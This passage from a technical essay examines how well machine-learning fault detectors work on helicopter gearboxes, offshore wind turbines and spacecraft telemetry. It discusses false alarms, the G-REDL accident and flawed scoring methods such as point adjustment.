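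The more impressive figure, in the last row, comes from a threshold of 0.98. GE had chosen it for British military Chinook helicopters, on which it was also testing the detector during the trial. On Bristow's data, that threshold would have cut alarms by 61%, from more than four a day to fewer than two. It would still have raised an alarm in 14 of the 15 example cases from 2007 and 2008, missing only a problem with an oil cooler fan.

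If the fan was the only real fault among the roughly 900 alarms that the higher threshold removed, raising the threshold would save money unless missing that fault cost more than investigating the false alarms. It probably wouldn't for a fan, but missing a fault in a gear whose failure could bring down the helicopter easily could, so a single threshold for every component may be too simple. Nobody checked whether the 900 alarms included other real faults, which is the bigger uncertainty.

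In nine of the new cases, both systems raised alarms, but the new detector's were usually earlier and clearer. In one case, the new detector gave consistent alarms on a pair of hydraulic drive gears from October 2007, a year before the existing system did. Bristow replaced the main gearbox and its attached accessory gearboxes in December 2008 after finding metal in the oil, and the readings returned to normal. The new detector detected every fault that the existing system did.

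Only one case was a possible fault that the existing system had missed altogether. It involved an accessory gearbox, which Bristow replaced in March 2008. The readings returned to normal, but again there was no workshop report.

One false alarm exposed a weakness in the influence factors. The detector gave consistent alarms on a gearbox input shaft, but each indicator looked normal by itself and the factors that Bristow could see did not indicate a cause. GE's specialists then looked at another type of factor, which they had kept out of the display because it was hard to interpret, and found an unusual relationship between two of the indicators. Nobody found out why, and GE and Bristow decided that no action was needed.

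Detectors that combine many indicators are valuable because they can detect such relationships, but this also makes some of their alarms hard to explain. An engineer who saw only the standard display would have had good reason to think the alarm was baseless.

Four other cases had no known cause. In one, a gear produced abnormally weak vibration from the first day of monitoring, though the instruments appeared to be fine. The vibration rose to a normal level over about a month, and the alarms stopped. The detector had worked as GE intended, because the readings were abnormal, but the alarms didn't point to anything Bristow could repair.

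GE ended the project by demonstrating prototype software to help with this sorting. One program suppressed repeat alarms unless the readings had changed. Another looked for patterns typical of faulty instruments or recent maintenance, which GE thought might cause most of the alarms. A third ranked alarms by severity and rarity, on the reasoning that sensor faults are common and serious gear faults are rare. All of them needed further work before anyone could use them in service.

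### The loss of G-REDL

On 1 April 2009, a Super Puma registered G-REDL was carrying 14 oil workers and two pilots to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke apart. The rotor separated, the helicopter fell into the sea, and everyone on board died. G-REDL belonged to a different operator, Bond Offshore Helicopters, and was a later model than the Super Pumas in the trials.

In *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that the failure began with a fatigue crack in one of eight small "planet" gears, which circle a central gear near the top of the gearbox. Each planet gear also forms the outer ring of its own bearing.

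The one warning came on 25 March, 36 flying hours before the accident, when the monitoring system registered metal on the chip detector next to these gears. An engineer found a particle just under 3 mm long, and Bond planned to replace the gearbox. This would have added little to its costs, because Eurocopter owned the gearboxes and leased them for a fixed charge per flying hour.

But the engineers then decided that the particle was a flake of silver or cadmium plating, which the manual described as unimportant. The manual described the types of particle but had no pictures of them. Bond cancelled the replacement. Laboratory tests after the accident showed that the particle was steel from the gear that failed.

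Past false alarms may have made this mistake more likely. Bond had replaced the rotor head on 1 March, and the same job had left harmless particles in the gearboxes of other helicopters, so the engineer who found this particle did not think it unusual.

Bond and Eurocopter also misunderstood each other when they discussed the problem by phone and email without using the standard form. Eurocopter's specialist believed the metal had come from another part of the gearbox. Nobody followed the manual's instruction to open the section containing the planet gears and look for more metal.

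Bond inspected the chip detectors every time the helicopter returned to Aberdeen, and found nothing else. The AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* lists the lack of further signs as a contributory factor, along with the response to the particle. A third factor was a ring of magnets inside the gearbox. Eurocopter had installed it to keep metal out of the lower gears, but it also made the metal less likely to reach a chip detector.

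### A fault the sensors did not register

The accident was an obvious test for GE's detector, so the AAIB asked GE to run the same method on G-REDL's vibration data. The analysis found no abnormality related to the failure. The readings for the planet gears and their bearings were well within the fleet's normal range.

Part of the problem was how the existing system processed the data. It had no alarm thresholds for bearings, and it used the wrong speed ratios to look for some patterns of bearing damage near the failed gear. But better settings might not have helped much. Jarvis and Sleight report that Eurocopter reviewed every case of damage to the outer ring of a planet gear's bearing on this model between the accident and August 2010. None had changed the vibration readings, and staff had found all of them through metal in the oil.

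Bearings produce weak, high-frequency vibration that fades quickly with distance. According to training notes from the maker of the monitoring system, a sensor is less likely to pick up a useful signal if it is farther from the bearing than the width of the bearing's outer ring. Planet gears also move around inside the gearbox, so the path from the bearing to the sensor keeps changing. The other gears add noise to the signal.

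If a fault leaves the readings unchanged, adjusting the threshold cannot help. Let b be the share of gearboxes with the fault, and a the share of healthy gearboxes that cross the threshold. The faulty ones produce the same range of scores, so the same share of them crosses it. The precision is then

b × a / (b × a + (1 − b) × a) = b

This is true at any threshold. If one gearbox in 10,000 has such a crack, a gearbox with an alarm still has a one in 10,000 chance of having one. Lowering the threshold catches more of these cracks, but no more than inspecting the same number of extra gearboxes at random would.

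Laboratory oil analysis might have helped. Operators used to send samples to laboratories, which can detect metal particles too small for a chip detector. In 1980, a related helicopter crashed in Brunei after a similar gearbox failure, killing all 12 people on board. A later analysis of its oil samples showed that they could have given a timely warning.

Eurocopter's predecessor, Aerospatiale, nevertheless stopped supporting this kind of oil analysis in 1986. It accepted that the method found some failures early, but argued that chip detectors and other checks were enough for safety. It also complained of extra costs and "unjustified" gearbox removals, which it blamed on careless procedures and poor analysis of the results. So false alarms had helped discredit a method that might have covered a gap in the vibration data.

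Jarvis and Sleight recommended that Eurocopter add another way to detect wear, such as analysing debris in the oil. They don't claim this would have saved G-REDL, whose crack may have released very little metal until late on.

The investigation also found that missing workshop reports caused problems beyond the GE trials. Workshops did not routinely send damaged planet gears for laboratory tests. One gear removed from another helicopter in 2005 did go to a laboratory, but nobody noticed that it had a crack extending below its hardened surface. Jarvis and Sleight think that if someone had, Eurocopter might have been able to take precautions before the accident.

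### Adoption and later accidents

After the loss of G-REDL, an industry task group endorsed GE's detector and asked operators serving the UK's oil and gas industry to introduce it as soon as possible. By December 2011, the helicopter maker AgustaWestland had licensed it for its AW139 fleet, and Eurocopter was developing its own version for two newer models. In *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (2012), GE also applied the method to tail rotor data, including data from three accidents and incidents.

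The CAA expected GE's detector, or an equivalent one, to make the monitoring of gearboxes and drive shafts satisfactory. That may be fair for most gears, but it seems too optimistic for the bearings in planet gears, because GE's analysis had found no sign of the failure in G-REDL.

Eurocopter also made changes unrelated to machine learning. It removed the ring of magnets and added colour pictures of metal particles to its manual.

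Another of Bond's helicopters, G-REDN, avoided an accident. In March 2011, its main chip detector collected several small particles, one of which was the type of steel used in planet gears. Bond monitored the gearbox closely for 25 flying hours, found nothing more and returned to normal checks. A routine inspection 87 hours after the first discovery found three more particles, and the gearbox turned out to have a damaged planet gear. On both helicopters, a period without new particles was poor evidence that the gearbox was healthy.

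In 2012, two Eurocopter EC225s ditched in the North Sea after a gearbox shaft cracked in each and the oil pumps stopped. The emergency lubrication was working on both helicopters, but a false warning indicated that it had failed, so the pilots landed on the water. Everyone survived. In 2016, another EC225 lost its rotor near Turøy in Norway because of a fatigue crack in a planet gear, and all 13 people on board died. The monitoring systems gave no warning in time.

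False alarms are also still a problem. *A Time-Frequency Analysis Based Filtering Policy for False Alarm Removal*, by Leoni, Palman and Tanelli, describes a filter that checks each alarm against the original vibration recording. Monitoring systems usually keep only the indicators and overwrite most of the recordings during the flight, but the last ones remain in memory after landing. Experts already look at these recordings when they investigate an alarm, and the filter automates that check.

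The filter measures how closely the shape of the recorded signal matches that of a healthy one and how much their mix of frequencies differs. It then calculates how far the result lies from the healthy range and dismisses the alarm if the distance is small. In a test on two AW169 helicopters, it removed every false alarm.

The test included only one fault per helicopter, so it gives little evidence of how often the filter would dismiss a true alarm. Even a filter that wrongly dismissed half of all true alarms would have a one in four chance of keeping both. Recordings were also available for only 9% of the sets of indicators from one helicopter and 23% from the other. Without a recording, the filter leaves the alarm in place, and an engineer has to investigate it as usual.

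## A floating wind turbine: one fault caught 7.8 hours early

*Diagnostic Digital Twin for Anomaly Detection in Floating Offshore Wind Energy* (Stadtmann and Rasheed, 2024) tests a learned detector on past data from Zefyros, a Norwegian research turbine that was the first full-scale floating wind turbine. The detector raised an alarm 7.8 hours before a fault stopped the turbine for 4.2 days. The turbine's commercial monitoring system had not picked up the problem. The result shows that the detector can work, but one fault is too few to tell how it would do on the next.

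Stadtmann and Rasheed attribute industry's distrust of detectors like theirs to a lack of interpretability and uncertainty estimates. They add that a missed fault can have severe consequences and that responding to false alarms can be expensive. They cite no survey, but their explanation fits what nuclear researchers and military officials reported. They say industry also distrusts physics-based methods, though less.

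### Six small networks

The study used one year of data from the turbine's control system, averaged to one reading a minute. Stadtmann and Rasheed trained on 60% of it and tested on the other 40%. They chose the split so that the year's few longer fault-related stops fell in the test data.

They built a separate normal-behaviour model for each of six temperatures: the gearbox oil, the shaft bearing, the generator's rotor and stator (its turning and fixed parts), and two readings from the shaft brakes. Each model is a tiny neural network with 14 nodes. Its inputs are all six temperatures, the air temperature and the blades' rotation speed.

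Each network's inputs include the temperature it has to predict. A perfect network would copy that input, and the residual would be zero even if the generator were overheating. The detector works partly because the training is imperfect. Because the temperatures rise and fall together, each network learned to draw on several of them instead of copying one.

Stadtmann and Rasheed set each threshold at 1.2 times the largest squared residual from normal operation. In degrees, that is only about 10% above the largest normal residual, since the square root of 1.2 is about 1.1. If that residual were 5 °C, the alarm would sound at about 5.5 °C. A single extreme reading in the training data can set the threshold, so a brief sensor error there could make the detector much less sensitive.

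The detector ignores stops and the hour after each restart, when the parts are still warming up. After a fault, it holds back alarms until all the residuals have returned to their normal range.

### The alarm and its explanation

In the test data, the generator rotor's temperature crossed its threshold first, and the stator's followed 94 minutes later. The detector raised no false alarms. The generator temperatures crossed their thresholds one other time, but the detector raised no alarm because the turbine was warming up after a stop.

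An unusual residual in one temperature can come from a different sensor. If the air-temperature sensor wrongly reports 30 °C in winter, the networks may predict the wrong temperatures for perfectly healthy parts. Stadtmann and Rasheed used SHAP to find the responsible signal, with three rules:

- If the predicted temperature's own reading accounts for more than 70% of the total SHAP contributions, that signal is responsible.
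- If several inputs contribute, but none more than in normal operation, the prediction is probably sound and the measured temperature is abnormal.
- If an input contributes at least 20% more than its normal maximum, that input is probably wrong, and the engineer has to compare the other networks.

On Zefyros, readings from the rotor and stator dominated, which pointed to the generator. Two sensors agreed, so a broken sensor is less likely. But the turbine's status codes record only when a fault began and how long it lasted, so the researchers could not check whether the generator had failed. Even if the diagnosis was right, a mechanic would know from it where to look but not what had gone wrong.

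Other developers have worked on the problem of one bad signal affecting the rest. *Fehler im Betrieb von Windenergieanlagen erkennen* (Rehwald, 2026) describes an open-source detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses all the readings and then reconstructs them. Because one wrong reading can produce residuals in every output, a method called ARCANA splits the readings into a part the network can reconstruct well and a remainder. The signals with the largest remainders best explain the alarm.

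Bad sensors are a serious problem offshore because crews usually replace them only during scheduled maintenance. In *Sensor-Error-Robust Normal Behavior Modeling for Wind Turbine Failure Prediction*, Chesterman, Nowé and Helsen (2025) found some sensor faults that had lasted several years. In one case, a faulty gearbox-oil sensor distorted the residuals for a bearing that had its own sensor. Their model lets engineers switch off a bad signal and keep using the others.

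The Zefyros detector sends its alarm as a text message with the farm, turbine, component, sensor and time, but no probability. Stadtmann and Rasheed blame industry's distrust on both missing interpretability and missing uncertainty estimates, and the detector helps only with the first.

### What 7.8 hours is worth at sea

With 7.8 hours' notice, an operator could probably shut the floating turbine down to limit the damage, but would struggle to arrange a repair, which requires a vessel, a crew, the right spare parts and calm enough weather. Stadtmann and Rasheed note that an unexpected failure can stop an offshore turbine for months. On land, the same notice may be enough to send a technician.

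This makes maintenance expensive even without detection errors. Operation and maintenance costs about $10 per megawatt-hour onshore and just over $30 offshore, based on US figures quoted by Chesterman and colleagues.

A false alarm can waste a maintenance trip. Hitachi Energy (2025), which sells software for the industry, assumes that an offshore trip costs $10,000 a day and that unplanned downtime at older wind farms costs $40,000 to $100,000 per turbine a year. At the lower figure, four wasted one-day trips per turbine each year would cancel out everything a perfect detector could save.

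The cost of a miss depends on how long the turbine would stand still. Zefyros has a capacity of 2.3 megawatts. If it runs at half power on average and its electricity sells for $100 per megawatt-hour, each lost day costs about $2,800. Ignoring repair costs, the rule from the first section gives:

| Stop that a warning would prevent | Lost electricity | A $10,000 trip is worth it if the chance of a fault is above |
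|---|---|---|
| 4.2 days | $11,600 | 46% |
| Three months | $248,000 | 4% |

So the same alarm may or may not justify a trip, depending on what the operator thinks is about to break. Given a text message without a probability, the operator has to guess both the chance of a fault and its cost.

Replacing a heavy part can require a jack-up vessel, which lifts itself out of the water on legs. According to the trade magazine Offshore, some UK wind farms need 1.4 jack-up campaigns a year, and better planning could save more than £1 million per campaign. The head of offshore operations at the energy company RWE told the magazine's readers that condition monitoring and AI help the company combine jobs into coordinated campaigns. Combining jobs requires weeks or months of warning, and a false alarm could add a healthy gearbox to the parts due for replacement.

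### How much one catch proves

Stadtmann and Rasheed calculated how likely a random alarm would be to come so soon before such a long stop. Of all the minutes when an alarm could have sounded, under 0.2% fell less than 7.8 hours before a stop of at least 4.2 days. A rough check gives a similar answer, since 7.8 hours is 0.09% of a year.

They conclude that the anomaly was very likely connected to the fault, and it probably was. But they took both numbers in the calculation from the event itself. If the alarm had come three days before a one-day stop, they could have used those numbers instead. A fairer test would set the rule in advance, for instance by counting any alarm in the week before a stop of at least a day. With three such stops in a year, a random alarm would have about a 6% chance of passing.

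The 0.2% is also not the chance that the detector's next alarm will be false. That chance depends on how often the detector raises false alarms, and the test period lasted only about five months. Even if the detector raised none in that time, the true rate could plausibly be as high as seven a year.

We learn even less from the study about recall. When a detector catches the only fault it is tested on, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 5% of faults. The detector may also have had more than one attempt, because the test data from Zefyros contained a few longer stops. Stadtmann and Rasheed do not report how many of the other longer stops came without a warning.

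Stadtmann and Rasheed also tested a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which uses its memory of earlier readings to predict the next one. Its residual rose during the generator anomaly, but not enough to cross the threshold. It raised two alarms at other times, but the turbine did not stop for more than an hour in the weeks after either one. When they retrained the LSTM twice on the same data, it flagged different anomalies each time, and they could not confidently connect any of them to a fault. The simpler networks gave much the same results in all three runs, partly because the researchers kept the best of three training attempts for each run.

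An operator who had bought the LSTM version would have missed the fault and perhaps chased two false alarms. The operator would also have had trouble knowing in advance which version to buy. Developers with only healthy data can tune a network to predict normal temperatures well, but both types predicted them well and only one caught the fault.

### Shadow running and the "told-you-so" effect

Stadtmann and Rasheed propose shadow running, in which the detector runs on live data but nobody acts on its alarms. They expect a "told-you-so" effect to build trust quickly once the detector has predicted enough faults without false alarms. People may well react this way, but a few early successes can create more trust than a detector deserves. For example, a detector that catches only half of all faults has a one in eight chance of catching the first three.

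Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that a detector catches at least 90% of faults. A detector with a recall of exactly 90% would catch n faults in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. That probability is 5.2% for 28 faults and 4.7% for 29, so the operator needs 29 catches in a row. If the detector misses one, it has to catch 45 out of 46.

The time this takes depends on the size of the fleet and how often the turbines fail:

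| Turbines | One major fault per turbine a year | One every nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 years | 261 years |
| 30 | 1 year | 9 years |
| 136 | 11 weeks | 2 years |

Major faults may be closer to the lower rate. Chesterman and colleagues studied about 1,000 turbine-years of data from 136 offshore turbines and tested their model on 22 gearbox or generator failures. The real number of failures was higher, because they had no failure list for one of the four wind farms and left out some unclear cases. But even five times as many would mean only one per turbine every nine years.

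A good detector could also fail the test. One that catches 95% of faults has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, so an operator who gives up after the first miss would probably reject it.

False alarms are quicker to measure because turbines spend most of their time running normally. If false alarms occur independently, three turbine-years without one show with 95% confidence that the average is below one per turbine per year. A fleet of 30 could collect that much data in five weeks, but the test should run for a full year to cover every season.

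The drawback of shadow running is that the operator lets faults develop after the detector has flagged them. Inspecting flagged turbines at the next planned visit would be a reasonable compromise. Someone also has to record what the crew finds, since missing workshop reports left many alarms in the helicopter trials unresolved. If the developer retrains the detector during the trial, the count should start again, as the LSTM's changing alarms show.

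Stadtmann and Rasheed say that researchers lack live data and companies find the expertise expensive. Software seems less of an obstacle, since Vervlimmeren (2025) describes a cloud-based system for predicting failures across several offshore wind farms.

### A shared test with 36 turbines

Past data from many turbines can replace some of those years of waiting. In *CARE to Compare*, Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024) published 89 years of data from 36 turbines at an onshore wind farm in Portugal and two offshore ones in Germany. They divided the data into 95 cases, each with a year for training and 4 to 98 days for testing. The test period led up to a fault in 44 cases and was normal in the other 51.

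They also created a score that combines four measures, each between 0 and 1:

| Measure | What a high value means |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Before a fault, the detector flags the abnormal readings and few others |
| Accuracy | It leaves most readings from healthy cases unflagged |
| Reliability | It raises alarms in faulty cases and few in healthy ones |
| Earliness | It flags much of the abnormal period, especially the first half |

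Coverage and reliability give precision more weight than recall. The total is

CARE = (coverage + 2 × accuracy + reliability + earliness) / 5

A detector that catches no faults scores 0. If a detector flags more than half of the healthy readings, its score is its accuracy, so flagging everything also scores 0. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the best detector that Gück and colleagues tried, an autoencoder, scored 0.66.

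An alarm requires a counter to reach 72. The counter goes up by one for each flagged ten-minute reading and down by one for each unflagged one, so an alarm takes at least 12 hours. The warning on Zefyros came only 7.8 hours before the stop, so it would have been too late to count. However, Gück and colleagues recommend a lower limit for shorter events.

Even carefully checked labels can be wrong. The current version of the data, Fraunhofer IEE's *Wind Turbine SCADA Data For Early Fault Detection* (2025), has 45 faulty cases instead of 44, because a turbine labeled normal turned out to have a damaged gearbox bearing. Under the old label, detectors lost points for correctly raising an alarm on that turbine.

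Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, used this version for an unusually strict test. They chose their detector using 23 turbines and then tested it on the other 13, which had 18 faulty cases and 19 healthy ones. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many related readings with a few combined ones and measures what the summary leaves out. They compared it with isolation forests, which look for readings that are easy to separate from the rest:

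| Detector | Faults caught, of 18 | False alarms in 19 healthy cases | CARE-style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, threshold from separate healthy data | 5 | 4 | 0.51 |
| PCA, threshold from its training data | 13 | 12 | 0.42 |
| Isolation forest, fixed setting | 13 | 17 | 0.25 |
| Isolation forest, tuned | 12 | 9 | 0.54 |

The isolation forest with a fixed setting raised an alarm more often in healthy cases (89%) than in faulty ones (72%), so its alarms were no use for detecting faults. The selected PCA detector, in the top row, raised far fewer alarms but missed 13 faults, including all five at the Portuguese farm. The sample is too small to tell whether the PCA detector is better or worse than the tuned isolation forest.

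The PCA detector's threshold should have flagged about 0.5% of healthy readings, but in the healthy test cases it flagged 13.5% on average. The water-treatment detectors in the first section also flagged too many healthy readings when conditions changed after training.

An operator would also see much lower precision than in this test, where about half the cases contain a fault. Five of the PCA detector's nine alarms were correct. If only one period in 100 led up to a fault, the same error rates would produce about 75 false alarms for each true one.

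Other studies report the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random faulty case higher than a random healthy one. *AI-enhanced diagnostics for manufacturer-independent validation of wind turbine performance* (Osterbrink, Ditzel and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.8 on the CARE data. *Hybrid Autoencoder-Based Framework for Early Fault Detection in Wind Turbines* (Nair, Babu and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.947, but it lists 12, 15 and 9 turbines at the three farms, while the dataset has 5, 9 and 22. It also gives no CARE score, so its result deserves little weight until someone reproduces it. An AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so an operator can't use it to predict how many alarms to expect.

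### Records from working offshore farms

Vibration data has produced better results than these. *SCADA-free wind turbine drivetrain health monitoring using a physics-informed multivariate autoencoder* (Jamil, Peeters and Helsen, 2026) tested a detector on several years of records from ten offshore turbines, each with 11 vibration sensors. Technicians had confirmed 19 faults. With a low threshold, the detector caught all 19 and raised six false alarms. With a higher threshold, it caught 18 and raised one false alarm, but its warnings came later.

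If the faults are typical, catching all 19 shows with 95% confidence that recall is at least 85%. But they may be easier to detect than average, because existing monitoring methods had found them before the technicians checked. A fault that those methods missed would not be among the 19.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Jamil and colleagues count 91 healthy cases, so six false alarms would be a rate of 7%. But they also say they looked for false alarms only on the two turbines without faults, because vibration from a damaged part can reach neighbouring sensors. Those two turbines have 22 sensors in total, which would make the rate 27%.

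Chesterman and colleagues tested their temperature model on far more turbines, and it detected 20 of the 22 failures. In one case the residuals began to rise about 18 months before the generator failed, early enough to plan a jack-up campaign. Both missed failures were in generators, where some faults are electrical and have little effect on temperature.

However, the standard for a detection was fairly loose. For each temperature signal, the researchers compared how often the residuals were abnormal in the 90 days before the failure and in the first 30 days of that operating period. They counted the failure as detected if abnormal residuals became more than 25% more common in any of the failed part's signals. There were usually about six to nine such signals, so one could rise that much by chance on a healthy turbine. Fifteen of the failures passed a stricter test, in which abnormal residuals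 had to become more than twice as common. The study gives no false-alarm rate for either test, so an operator could not use it to estimate how many boat trips would be wasted on false alarms.

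## Spacecraft telemetry and the test scores that did not hold up

Space agencies have published some of the most widely used test data for learned fault detectors. Researchers have since found serious problems with much of the public test data and a common way of scoring detectors on it, so operators often have good reason to doubt published accuracy figures.

### NASA's detector

A spacecraft sends home telemetry, meaning readings such as temperatures, voltages and radiation levels from up to thousands of channels. Operators mostly check these against fixed limits. Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues built a machine-learning alternative at NASA and tested it on telemetry from the Curiosity rover and SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture (*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, 2018).

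The detector has a separate neural network for each channel, an LSTM like the one that failed on the floating wind turbine. Each network predicts its channel's next reading from the previous 250 and from the commands sent to the spacecraft. The software smooths the residuals and sets a new threshold for each batch of data. A final step, called pruning, cancels an alarm if its highest residual does not clearly exceed the ordinary ones.

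Hundman and colleagues collected 105 known anomalies from incident reports. Without pruning, the detector caught 85% of them, but only 49% of its alarms were correct. Pruning raised the share of correct alarms to 87.5% and lowered the share of anomalies caught to 80%.

They warn that this precision is too optimistic. They tested only channels with a known anomaly, and only for about five days around it, which amounts to assuming that every channel has an anomaly every five days. For SMAP, the published figures imply 59 correct alarms and 10 false ones on 55 channels over five days. If the satellite's other channels had false alarms at the same rate, the 700 or so channels in NASA's pilot project would produce about 25 false alarms a day.

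The pilot used stricter settings, so the real number was probably lower. It had also found several confirmed anomalies since October 2017. But Hundman and colleagues describe false alarms as a major obstacle to adoption, and say investigating even a couple of them can put engineers off.

### What mission operators asked for

The European Space Agency (ESA) later built a test to meet the needs of its own spacecraft engineers. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) released data from two unnamed satellites, covering 17.5 years in total. Engineers and machine-learning specialists labelled about 150 anomalies and 690 "rare nominal events", which are unusual but expected changes such as manoeuvres and planned resets.

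The engineers ranked what they wanted from a detector:

1. Few false alarms, while catching as many events as possible
2. The names of the affected subsystems and channels
3. One alarm per event, without repeats
4. An accurate start time
5. An accurate duration

The benchmark compares detectors on one requirement at a time and moves to the next only to break a tie. A detector with too many false alarms therefore loses even if it names every channel correctly. Kotowski and colleagues rank naming channels second because a detector that doesn't do it has little practical use and may reduce operators' trust.

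For the first requirement, the benchmark counts events rather than samples. A ten-minute fault and a ten-day fault each count once, and any overlap between an alarm and the event is enough. It then combines precision P and recall R into an F0.5 score between 0 and 1:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

This gives more weight to precision than to recall. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.78, but one with the two figures swapped scores 0.55. Scania's prices favor recall instead, because a miss costs far more than a false alarm. One possible reason for favoring precision on spacecraft is that engineers already have limit alarms and manual checks, so they may still notice a fault that the new detector misses.

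Counting events lets a detector that flags every sample score well, because its single continuous alarm overlaps every fault and so counts as correct. The benchmark corrects for this by multiplying the precision by the share of normal time that the detector leaves unflagged, which is zero for such a detector.

Kotowski and colleagues trained several common detectors on the first half of each satellite's data and tested them on the second. They also ran each test on a small, easier-to-handle group of channels. The best results were:

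| Test | Best detector | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | NASA's, adapted, with pruning | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| Mission 1, all 58 channels | NASA's, adapted, with pruning | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Isolation forest | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Mission 2, all 47 channels | Five-standard-deviation limit | 0.203 | 0.972 | 0.241 |

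When all of the first satellite's channels were included, its engineers could have received up to 19 false alarms for each true one. Every extra channel adds another chance for a false alarm, and a false alarm on one channel often spreads to others.

The one high score on both precision and recall, 0.949, is less impressive than it looks because the 11 channels it was measured on contain mainly rare nominal events that make the readings jump suddenly. None of the detectors could tell planned events from real anomalies, and none accurately identified the nine real anomalies in the second satellite's test data.

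### A competition and newer methods

ESA then ran a public competition with data from the first satellite. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry that finished third with an F0.5 of 0.853. The entry trains many small models on each channel and combines their outputs.

This is far above the benchmark's 0.061, but the competition used its own hidden test data, and this entry was trained on labelled anomalies, which most operators don't have. The competition also treated planned events as anomalies. An alarm counted as correct if it overlapped an anomaly on any channel, so entrants did not have to meet the engineers' second requirement.

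During the competition, entrants could see their scores on 35% of the test data. The organisers used the other 65% for the final ranking. Allegrini and Pompei's entry led on the 35% with a score of 0.931 but dropped to third in the final ranking.

They later published scores for 21 versions of their method. The version with the best score on the visible part, 0.929, scored 0.853 on the rest. Another scored 0.856 on the visible part but 0.900 on the rest, and a third fell from 0.587 to 0.243. When developers try many versions and report the best, some of its lead is usually luck, and an operator who sees only that score can't tell how much.

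*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared three neural networks trained on labelled anomalies with two simple methods that need no labels. On the first satellite's full set of channels, the best network scored 0.781. ECOD, one of the simple methods, looks for readings at the extremes of each channel's range and scored 0.065. On the six-channel group, ECOD scored highest, at 0.448, and the best network scored 0.408.

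The networks' figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Nguyen and colleagues define accuracy as correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, false alarms and misses, so accuracy can never be higher than precision. But they report an accuracy of 0.977 and a precision of 0.832 for the best network. The simple methods' figures don't break this rule, so the team may have scored the networks by sample and the simple methods by event. One network also has identical results for the two satellites, to four decimal places on all five measures, which is probably a copying error.

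Two other recent studies use ESA's event-based score under conditions closer to real operations. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) updates its detector month by month, so it never learns from data recorded after the period it is checking. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) tests detectors meant to run on the spacecraft, and counts anomalies less than 60 seconds apart as one event.

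### How random alarms can score 91%

Many studies of fault detectors have instead used a 2018 scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags even one sample during a fault, the rule counts every sample of that fault as detected. The rationale is that one alert at any time during a fault may be enough for the operator to react. The rule does not change how false alarms are counted.

Suppose a recording has 100,000 normal samples and ten faults of 500 samples each. A useless detector raises alarms at random on 1% of the samples. On average, it flags 1,000 normal samples and 50 of the 5,000 faulty ones.

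With point adjustment, the detector needs only one hit per fault. The chance that it misses all 500 samples is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so it gets credit for 99.3% of the faulty samples. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, changes as follows:

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty samples counted as detected | 50 | 4,967 |
| Faulty samples counted as missed | 4,950 | 33 |
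| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 4.8% | 83.2% |
| Recall | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| F1 | 1.7% | 90.6% |

If the machine records one sample a minute, this detector gives the operator about 14 false alarms a day. ESA's event-based score reflects this, because the random alarms form about 990 separate false events against ten true ones. Precision is therefore about 1%, and the F0.5 score is 0.012.

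The inflation depends on how long the faults last. If the same 5,000 faulty samples came from 100 faults of 50 samples each, random alarms would score about 50% after adjustment. Test data with a few very long faults therefore inflates the scores of every detector, including useless ones.

Kim and colleagues showed that this happens on real test data in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021). Random scores could easily match the best published methods when point adjustment was used. An untrained neural network did about as well as existing methods without it.

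The rule can also greatly inflate the score of a detector that isn't random. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which it raises an F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) notes that the rule also ignores delay. An alarm in the last minute of a fault, when the machine may already have broken, counts as much as one in the first.

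Kim and colleagues proposed adjusting the score only if the detector flags at least a set share of the fault's samples. If that share were 20%, the random detector above would have to flag 100 samples in a fault where it averages five, so it would almost never benefit. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another version, which gives credit only if the alarm comes within a fixed number of samples of the fault's start.

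Researchers have known about the problem for years, but *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) says they still often overlook it.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether a random detector could also score well on the newer measures. In a single run, it mostly did not. On affiliation-F1, which rewards alarms for being close to a fault, the random detector came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of the recordings. For measures based on precision and recall, and for the one proposed by Kim and colleagues, the figure was at most 2%.

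The result changed when Lyu reported the best of several random attempts. Random scores did this well under affiliation-F1 on a quarter of the recordings with three attempts, and on 98% with 41. Results under the measures based on precision and recall hardly changed. So a developer who runs a detector many times and publishes only the best result can produce a misleading score even with a sound measure.

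### Test data that was too easy

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argue that much of the test data is no good either. They examined four popular collections, from Yahoo, NASA, the software company Numenta and a university research group. They found four faults:

- **Many anomalies are too easy to find.** Wu and Keogh solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 recordings with a single line of code each. In about half of NASA's, the reading changes by several orders of magnitude.
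- **Anomalies are too common.** In some NASA recordings, one anomaly takes up more than half of the test data.
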